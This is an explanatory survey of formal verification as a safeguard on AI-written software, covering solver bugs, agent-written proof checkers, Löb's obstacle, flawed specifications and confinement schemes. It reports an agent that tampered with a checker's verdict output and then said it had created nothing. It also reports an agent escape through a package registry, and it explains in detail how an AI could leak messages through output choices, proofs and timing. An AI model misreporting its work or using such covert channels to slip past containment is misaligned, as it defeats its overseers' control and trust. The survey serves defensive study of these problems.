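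TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how easily this can happen. TBTL develops NAVe, a verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let people prove facts about secret data without revealing it. NAVe relies on an SMT solver called cvc5. While testing NAVe, TBTL found that cvc5 declared this equation unsolvable:

2a + b = 4

The arithmetic wraps round at a very large prime number, which makes no difference here. One solution is a = 2 and b = 0. But cvc5 treated 2a + b as a two-digit binary number, which can't exceed 3, without first checking that a and b were binary digits. This check came a few lines too late in the code. TBTL's fix, which cvc5's developers merged on 27 February 2026, moved six lines. Until then, NAVe and at least one other verifier could in principle have declared a flawed program safe.

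Z3 has had dozens of soundness bugs too. Philipp found that, with its default settings, it gave wrong answers about finite sets. This doesn't affect Verus, which never sends Z3 queries about them.

Certificates for the solver's answers would catch errors like these, but not errors in the query it is given. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of Verus he used that let it accept a false claim about a program. In each, Verus sends Z3 the wrong query and Z3 solves it correctly, so a certificate for the answer would be valid.

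### Checkers that AI agents wrote

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents write his checkers. The agents mostly ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and produced 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust. People reviewed only the specifications, not the code or proofs. The specifications are about 2,500 lines of Isabelle and a similar amount that restates them for Verus.

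For most kinds of certificate, the agents first defined in Isabelle what the checker had to guarantee, proved a checker sound, and had Isabelle generate a slow program from it. Other agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust and proved it sound with Verus. Verus relies on Z3, and the checkers were supposed to remove the need to trust Z3, so relying on the Verus proofs alone would be circular. The agents therefore modified Z3 to produce certificates, and the checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus had needed for 20 Rust packages, including the checkers themselves. The Isabelle-generated checkers avoid this circularity because their soundness proofs depend on neither Verus nor Z3.

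The other 17 packages were small examples that Philipp or his agents had written, so the perfect score is weak evidence about Verus programs in general. A flaw at one stage of the project is more informative. Verus would still verify the checker if someone swapped its "accept" and "reject" exits, because the theorem covered the checker's decision but not the line of text that reported it. The altered program printed "verified" for every proof it rejected.

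In another case, the agents wrote a program to confirm that Verus's last translation step preserved the meaning of each question. It reported complete success, but four of six independent reviews found faults in the definitions behind it. The fourth produced a false claim that passed every check, because two programs split the same text into symbols differently. The reviewers were also AI agents, without access to the contexts of the agents that wrote the program.

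Philipp also planted defects to test the whole system. The verified checkers rejected all five bad refutations. The surrounding tools did worse, allowing an agent to change a protected specification through ordinary shell commands and passing all seven kinds of empty test, including one that compared a file with itself. In an earlier trial, an agent told to attack the system had altered the function that prints the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. After repairs, the tools stopped every planted defect, but they still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

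Philipp's specification for LRAT has the same gap as `unsat_sound`. It only requires accepted refutations to be valid, so a checker that rejected valid ones whenever it detected a secret trigger would satisfy it. Nearly all the agents also used the same model, so a specification's authors and reviewers could share a misunderstanding. This matters less for the proofs, because different kernels and solvers checked them.

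*LARK* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to AI-written programs for graphics processors. The task fixes the theorem before anyone has seen the program. Agents then have to write a new proof for each program, which Lean checks. An agent's mistake about a program can make the proof fail, but it can't produce a certificate for a different theorem.

### Replacing the checker itself

An AI system might also propose replacing the checker used on its own proofs, perhaps because the current one is slow. Jared Davis's proof assistant Milawa permits this on one condition, and Davis and Myreen explain how it works in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015).

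Milawa starts with a simple proof checker, about 800 lines of Lisp, which Davis's Milawa website calls A. It accepts only proofs that spell out every step, and such proofs get very long. Even the proof that a list is always bigger than anything it contains needed 4.7 million nodes.

Checker A has a rule that derives "Q or R" from a statement R, so deriving "P or Q or R" from R takes two steps. Suppose a new checker, B, allows this in one step. Before Milawa switches to B, someone has to prove the fidelity claim that whenever B accepts a proof of a statement, there is a fully detailed proof of the same statement that A would accept. This is easy for the new rule, because two old steps can always replace the new one. Nobody has to write out the longer proof, because it only has to exist.

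Checker A checks the proof of checker B's fidelity claim. B then checks the proof of the next checker C's claim, and this proof can be shorter because it can use B's rules. C's claim still refers to A, so errors can't build up along the chain. Milawa goes through ten replacements, and the last accepts whole tactics as single steps. Davis and Myreen also proved the starting kernel sound in another proof assistant, HOL4, down to the machine code. Their theorem implies that no series of replacements can make Milawa prove that true equals false.

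An AI could write B without anyone having to trust the AI. But B can only improve on A's speed, because the fidelity claim requires that A can prove everything B proves. If B used an additional axiom to prove something that A can't, Milawa would reject B, even if the axiom were true.

### Löb's theorem

A more permissive rule would accept any replacement verifier that can be proved to accept only true statements. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem limits this rule. Let S be a formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only if S already proves P.

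The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if S proves L, then P".

1. Suppose S proves L. Then S can also prove that it proves L, by checking the proof. Combined with what L states, this gives a proof of P.
2. S can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves P".
3. By assumption, S also proves "if S proves P, then P". Together these give "if S proves L, then P", which is L. So S has proved L.
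4. By the first step, S proves P.

If P is False, this becomes Gödel's theorem that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

Suppose a program acts only when S proves that the action is safe, and it must decide whether to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor in general, the program has to prove in S that any action S proves safe is safe. This includes the claim "if S proves that deleting the backups is safe, then deleting the backups is safe". By Löb's theorem, S would then prove that deleting the backups is safe. The same argument applies to every other action, so a program that could approve its successor in general would also approve any action at all.

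Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013, and LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls it the Löbian obstacle. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concludes that each successor in such a chain must reason in a weaker system than its predecessor. Milawa avoids the obstacle because its fidelity claim is only that A proves anything B proves, with no mention of truth. Trust in A comes from the people who use Milawa.

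Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems that search only for proofs up to a given length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that this version holds under weaker assumptions about how long those proofs get.

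Another response is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to self-referring sentences and three conditions on belief or provability, and proposes two logics that avoid it. These logics may suit models of human-like belief, but they are less useful for a proof assistant, where the conditions just describe how checking works. Proofs can be combined, and a system can confirm that a proof it has found is a proof.

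### Paying for self-approval with stronger assumptions

Fallenstein and Kumar worked out how much a system has to assume to trust its successors. They modelled the logic of HOL inside HOL4 and automated proofs of the form "if the inner system proves P, then P". Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the outer system makes an extra assumption, that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If every version may approve the next, one additional assumption isn't enough. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore count the updates still to come:

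| Updates still to come | Nested inaccessible cardinals assumed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 |

The first version can trust a proof that its replacement is safe for two further updates, because that proof assumes only two of the cardinals. The replacement can trust the next version for the same reason. Every version has to prove the same general statement, that for any number t, it is safe for t updates if t such cardinals exist, so the requirement doesn't get weaker along the chain. But somebody outside the system has to assume that t such cardinals exist for every t, which no version can prove.

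Unlike Milawa, this approach would also allow a replacement that proves more than the old version could. But Fallenstein and Kumar built the reasoning tools, not a self-replacing system. MIRI, the institute where Fallenstein worked, reported in *New paper* (2015) that the implementation ran into difficulties that were not apparent from the theory, and named toy models of such agents as the next step.

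Fallenstein and Kumar also describe an arrangement that takes much less work. The operating system accepts an update only if it comes with a proof of safety and leaves the proof checker and the replacement mechanism unchanged. A simple comparison of the code can confirm that these parts are the same. People then have to establish the checker's soundness only once, from outside the system, and no version has to prove a new one sound.

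## What effects of an AI system remain after its proof has been accepted?

If the kernel has no bugs and its logic is consistent, an accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement is true. The AI that wrote the proof can still do any harm that the statement doesn't rule out, and a true statement about a program may not hold for the machine that runs it. If the statement allows several outputs, the AI chooses one, and its choice can carry information.

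### A specification that a harmful program satisfies

Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that clears old files out of a folder, with a proof that it leaves no file more than 30 days old. In Lean, the specification could look like this:

```
structure File where
  name : String
  age  : Nat

def Cleans (clean : List File → List File) : Prop :=
  ∀ files, ∀ f ∈ clean files, f.age ≤ 30
```

The function `clean` takes the list of files in the folder and returns the list of files to keep. The specification requires every file on the second list to be at most 30 days old. The following program deletes everything, and its proof takes one line:

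```
def wipe (_ : List File) : List File := []

theorem wipe_cleans : Cleans wipe := by simp [Cleans, wipe]
```

An empty list contains no old files, so the kernel is right to accept the proof. The specification should also have required recent files to survive:

```
def CleansSafely (clean : List File → List File) : Prop :=
  ∀ files f, f ∈ clean files ↔ f ∈ files ∧ f.age ≤ 30
```

Now the program has to keep a file exactly when the file was in the folder and is at most 30 days old, so `wipe` no longer qualifies. But this version allows duplicates. A program that listed every recent file a million times would satisfy it, and could fill the disk if other code made the copies. The company can prevent this by requiring the result to equal `files.filter (fun f => f.age ≤ 30)`, which leaves only one correct list for each folder.

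Even then, the specification assumes each file's age is accurate. If the computer's clock jumps ahead by a year, every file appears to be more than 30 days old, and the verified program returns an empty list, as specified.

People can catch some of these mistakes by trying out the specification before proving anything. Varun Pant, who leads formal-verification teams at Amazon's cloud service, recommends this in a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026). Whether a person or an AI wrote the specification, someone should review it or test it on concrete cases. Testing `Cleans` on a folder with one recent file would have exposed its fault.

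Specifications get harder to review as they grow. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that people can have to audit a thousand lines of Lean for a full cryptographic protocol. Succinct's staff still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand, especially after Claude had put the Lean statements next to their English versions.

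Mathematical definitions can take far longer to get right. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler assumed that a solid has no such cavity, and mathematicians took about a hundred years to find a definition that excluded all the exceptions. A kernel could have checked a proof for any one definition, but it couldn't have determined which definition Euler needed.

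### The verified program and the machine that runs it

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had an AI agent, Claude, look for bugs in lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of the compression library zlib. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains that he first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't assume the code was flawless and give up. Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times.

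They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two bugs, one of them in Lean's runtime. Before setting aside memory for an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size for its own records, but it didn't check whether the sum still fitted into a 64-bit number. If the largest possible number were 255, a request for 250 bytes would become a request for 18, because 250 plus 24 is 274, which wraps round to 18. The program could then write far past the end of its allotted memory, which is the kind of error attackers use to take control of programs. Every version of Lean 4 up to that month had the bug, and a fix was pending.

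The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. An archive records the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes could therefore crash the program. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part of lean-zip. The main theorem doesn't protect against hostile archives either, because it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself.

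Gopinathan was impressed that the verified code survived so many fuzzing runs. This result is better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for the proofs, because Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, verified or not, and the unverified archive code had no memory error of its own either. He cites a stronger comparison from 2011, when researchers testing C compilers found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization passes but did find some in its unverified front end.

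*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes in general terms what a safety proof leaves open. In logic, a Π1 claim is that every case passes some mechanical check, and a Σ1 claim is that at least one does. A typical safety statement about a program P is Π1: running P on any input, for any number of steps, causes no violation. No list of passed tests establishes this, because each test covers one input and one length of run.

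A better AI tester doesn't remove the problem. Kang and Kim prove that any search for exploits that always stops after some computable number of attempts will miss exploits in infinitely many unsafe programs, however cleverly it chooses what to try. This limits methods meant to work for all programs, but engineers can still design a particular program so that its safety can be proved.

The usual proof relies on an invariant, a property that is true when P starts, survives every step, and rules out a violation. Kang and Kim list four conditions under which such a proof protects a real system. The verifier must be sound, the logic must be consistent, the formal definition of a violation must match what people mean by one, and the deployed system must not be able to do anything the model of P can't do.

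Consistency is enough for the second condition, even though a consistent logic can prove some false statements. Suppose a logic proves that P is safe when it isn't. Then some input makes P cause a violation after a finite number of steps. The finite calculation that confirms this can be done within the logic, so the logic also proves that P is unsafe and is therefore inconsistent.

Nobody can prove the consistency of Lean's logic without assuming something stronger, but every Lean proof shares this one assumption, and logicians have studied such assumptions for a century. Whether the formal model matches the deployed system is a much bigger worry, because that has to be established again for every system. Kang and Kim's example is the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, when about 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents got out of their test environment through its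 package registry, the one component with limited internet access. The test setup modeled the registry as a way to fetch software packages, but the agents could also make it send other requests. A valid proof about that model of the registry would not have prevented the escape.

### How much information a permitted output can carry

Even if the specification is right and the machine follows it, an AI may be able to send a message through its choice of output. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use an untrusted program without letting it pass confidential data to the program's owner. A customer who gets wrong results has evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no sign. One of his examples is the bill for using the program, because the program can encode data in it and the owner has to receive a copy. He estimated that strict rules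 on the bill's format could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

If a specification permits N different outputs, the AI can use each to stand for a different message, so it can pass up to log2 N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Suppose an AI itself returns the list of files to keep, with a proof that the list satisfies the specification. The specification lets it keep or delete files that are exactly 30 days old and fixes everything else, including the order of the list. If ten files are exactly 30 days old, the AI can choose among N = 2^10 = 1,024 permitted lists, so log2 N = 10. It could encode a message by keeping a file for 1 and deleting it for 0. Five files are then enough for a letter of the alphabet, and 13 such runs are enough for a 128-bit encryption key. If the specification instead requires the AI to keep all ten files, N = 1 and log2 N =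 0, so the AI can return only the list that any correct program would have returned.

The proof itself has no such limit on how much information it can carry. An AI can choose the names in a proof, reorder its steps or add pointless ones without changing the theorem it proves. For example, `fun n => Eq.refl n` and `fun k => Eq.refl k` prove the same theorem. A thousand freely chosen bytes could carry up to 8,000 bits, even when N = 1. The company can close this channel by having the kernel check the proof and then deleting it before anyone reads it. DeMillo and Lipton complain that a machine-checked proof conveys only one bit, "verified" or "not verified", but this is an advantage for containment.

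But the AI can also control that one bit, since it can submit a bad proof on purpose. An observer who sees whether a list arrives can therefore distinguish two messages even when N = 1. The time of arrival is a further channel. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines a timing channel as one that conveys information by when something happens rather than by what happens. If the observer can tell 64 arrival times apart, each outcome can stand for 64 messages instead of one:

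| What the observer sees | N = 1 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| An accepted list, every time | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| An accepted list or a refusal | 1 bit | About 10.001 bits |
| An accepted list or a refusal, at one of 64 times | 7 bits | About 16.001 bits |

In the bottom row, two outcomes, each possible at 64 different times, give 128 messages, or 7 bits. A specification that leaves the AI no choice can therefore still allow a leak on every run.

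Lampson proposed that the customer should determine everything that goes into such channels and that the operating system should enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. Here, the company could release every list exactly one minute after the request. If no valid list had arrived by then, a simple trusted program could supply the one correct list, so nobody outside would notice the refusal. With N = 1,024, trusted code could delete all the files that were exactly 30 days old, whatever the AI had chosen. These measures work only because the task is easy. If the AI's output is a program or a design that people couldn't have produced themselves, they have no trusted substitute and no practical way to remove the AI's choices.

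Some channels are also hard to notice. Lampson describes how two programs can communicate through file locks, which stop one program from opening a file while another is writing to it. One program locks or releases the file, and the other learns one bit by trying to open it. A program can also send a signal by varying how much it computes, which slightly changes the speed of everything else on the machine. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate as an easier option.

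Such a limit restricts how much an AI can transmit, but even a very short message can do damage. Sending an encryption key takes many bits, while a single bit could tell an accomplice when to start an attack.

### Requiring a proof before code runs

Proofs can serve as a gate between an untrusted author and a machine. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), designed such a gate for programs from strangers:

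1. The user publishes a safety policy, which states what a program may do and under what conditions.
2. The author writes the program and runs a generator that turns its instructions into a logical formula. For an instruction that reads memory at address r + 8, the formula includes the condition that r + 8 is an address the program may read.
3. The author proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
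4. The user generates the formula again from the program that arrived, checks the proof against it, and then runs the program without further safety checks.

If someone tampers with the program in transit, the formula normally changes and the proof no longer proves it. If the proof still holds, the altered program is safe too.

Necula's example was a hand-optimized function that adds up the integers in a list. His policy required it to read only permitted memory and return an integer. A function that always returned 0 would also have met this policy. So would one that never finished, because the guarantee about the result applies only if the function finishes. In a related experiment with packet filters, which are small programs that select network messages for an operating system, checking the proof took one to three milliseconds. The filters then ran much faster than those made safe by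 other methods.

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, apply the idea to code that an AI suggests to a programmer. The programmer picks safety rules from a list, such as "no file path contains two dots in a row". Two dots mean "go up one folder", so they can let a program leave the folder it is supposed to stay in. The tool attaches the rules as conditions to the functions that access the file system, and the AI has to prove that its code meets the conditions wherever it calls those functions. The proofs are in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier relies on an SMT solver's answers instead of a proof kernel.

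Kamran and colleagues tested GPT-4 on one task, adding a user-supplied file name to a fixed folder path. Its ordinary Python code allowed names that led out of the folder. Its Dafny code passed the verifier on the first attempt, for about 11 cents. GPT-4 had added conditions to the function, so that any verified code calling it must first prove that the name is safe. If these conditions had contradicted each other, the function would have passed only because no verified code could call it. To check for this, the researchers inserted a false claim into the function. Dafny accepts such a claim only in code that can never run.

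A single simple task is little evidence about larger programs, but another example from Kamran and colleagues shows the limits of the rule about paths. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, had to complete a function for loading a public encryption key, but its code loaded the private key. The rule would have allowed this because the path contained no double dots. Kamran and colleagues' tool also offers a rule against opening sensitive files, but somebody would have had to select it.

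Quinn Dougherty's formal confinement prototype applies Lampson's rules to an AI. The user states in Lean what is true before a program runs and what must be true afterwards. The AI answers with a program and a proof that the program meets these conditions. The program has to be in Imp, a tiny teaching language with variables, arithmetic and loops. Imp has no files or network connections, so the prototype satisfies most of Lampson's rules with almost no extra work.

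Suppose the user wants a program to set y to twice x and requires y = 2x after the run. A program that sets both variables to 0 satisfies this. The user can rule it out by requiring y = 2a, where a is the starting value of x. The program could still store a message in a third variable, z, so the interface should release only y.

Dougherty found that writing a proof took between 1.5 and 4.2 times as much work as writing the program itself. At those ratios, an AI that writes a program in 1,000 tokens would need another 1,500 to 4,200 for the proof. These figures come from very small programs, and Dougherty doesn't claim that the method would contain a scheming superintelligence.

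### Verifying the software around an agent

An AI agent takes many actions in turn, and asking it for a new proof each time would be slow. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) instead verify the software that carries out the actions. They chose PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, and gave the agent four types of action. The framework may read only files inside a chosen folder and run only tools on an approved list, and it must stop after a fixed number of steps.

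The proof treats the agent as a procedure that may return any action of those four types. Its core is an induction like the one for a theorem type. At the start, the framework has done nothing forbidden. If the agent then requests a file, the framework reads it if it is permitted and rejects the request if the file is outside the folder. Either way, the framework has still done nothing forbidden. The result doesn't depend on the agent's capabilities or goals.

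Moon and Varshney had AI models write the specifications and proofs. They ran this process four times on two example agents, with and without a barrier that hid the framework's code from the model while it wrote the safety property. Dafny accepted every final proof in under three seconds.

One of the accepted specifications didn't restrict its agent at all. The template for this agent, the second one, had a field for recording a type of action, but the field's name didn't match what the agent did. Without the barrier, the model identified the mismatch and never wrote to the field. The property required every recorded action to be a permitted one, so with no recorded actions it was automatically true, for the same reason that `wipe` satisfied `Cleans`. Three automatic tests of specification quality missed this. With the barrier, the model used the field for the closest matching action, so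 the property did restrict the agent.

Even a good specification of this kind covers only actions, and Moon and Varshney exclude deception and manipulation. An agent with permission to send email can still send false statements. The proof also doesn't cover timing, and permitted actions can carry messages. If the folder contains 1,024 files, an agent can pass 10 bits to anyone who sees which file it reads. The proof guarantees less when the permitted actions are broad, and almost nothing if one of them is "run any command".

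### The case for provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending such gates to much of the world's infrastructure. In this plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs. Powerful hardware runs only programs that have a suitable proof, and machines that could cause great harm, such as drones and DNA synthesizers, also need one to operate. People write the specifications with help from AI.

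They expect that most of the deployed programs won't be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. His group trained a network to add numbers, automatically extracted a Python program from it, and proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly. Nobody knows how to do the same for the abilities that make a large language model useful.

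This table compares the five proposals:

| Proposal | Property proved | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | The program reads only permitted memory and returns a value of the right type | The policy, the formula generator, the proof checker and the processor |
| Proof-carrying completions | File operations follow the selected rules | The hand-written conditions, the file-system functions and Dafny |
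| Formal confinement | The result satisfies the user's condition | The condition, Lean and whatever runs the Imp program |
| Verified PocketFlow | Every action follows the policy | The policy, Dafny, the code that passes on the AI's actions, and the absence of any other way out |
| Provably safe systems | Whatever specification society agrees on | The specification, the models of the physical world and the hardware |

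The first four have working prototypes for narrow properties, while the last is a plan that covers far more ambitious ones. Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants to be sure that an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should require a proof of this. Their more modest examples include a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials, which they consider easy to specify. But such a computer would still let in somebody who had tricked an employee into revealing a password.

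### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the worst dangers from AI involve people and the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but no tool could prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

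Some harms are difficult even to define. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. Misinformation is no easier to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had picked an impossibly broad property, that a DNA sequence could never hurt anyone. Tegmark and Omohundro give the narrower example of DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, because comparing an order with a list of known pathogens is an ordinary calculation that people can specify exactly. But this check doesn't protect anyone from a new pathogen, which is what people fear from a very capable AI.

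Omohundro replies to critics that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, rather than having to verify the world as it is. He says physics and engineering already supply good models of how materials and machines behave. He also says he aims to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, not to prove that a humanlike mind will always act safely.

That works best when the designer controls everything that matters. One participant in the debate gave a counterexample that involves only software. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests to a database on the internet, and a particular sequence of them triggers an unknown bug. To prove that the program never does this, one would need to know the code of every system it might contact. Omohundro would protect the database with its own proof. The program's safety then depends on other people verifying their systems, and until they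 do, a verified program can still damage unverified ones.

The effort required used to be a strong objection as well. *CSLib* (2026), which describes a planned Lean library for computer science, cites one verified system that took over 20 person-years and about 480,000 lines of specification and proof. The library is meant to reduce this effort by supplying verified components and giving AI systems a common language for specifications. The objection has already weakened, since ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip on their own, and Philipp's agents wrote verified checkers tens of thousands of lines long. The effort of reading specifications has fallen much less, because people still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted.

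The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of general AI systems. One reason is that a company that restricts itself to verified programs may lose to one that sells a more capable general model. Max von Hippel, who wants to confine AI with proofs, concedes much of this. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, he writes that proofs can't stop a model from teaching someone how to make a chemical weapon, and that they cost more than having no safety system. They also don't prevent the wider effects of an AI doing what its owner wants, such as gambling on house prices. He defends the approach because it solves some problems for which he knows of no better solution.

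In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark responds to competition by proposing a ban on artificial general intelligence without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. He compares the ban to the rules for selling new drugs. But drug regulators rely on trials rather than mathematical proofs of safety, and trials give estimates and can miss rare side effects. An AI company could meet a standard like that with careful testing, which is the kind of evidence that Tegmark and Omohundro set out to replace in their paper.
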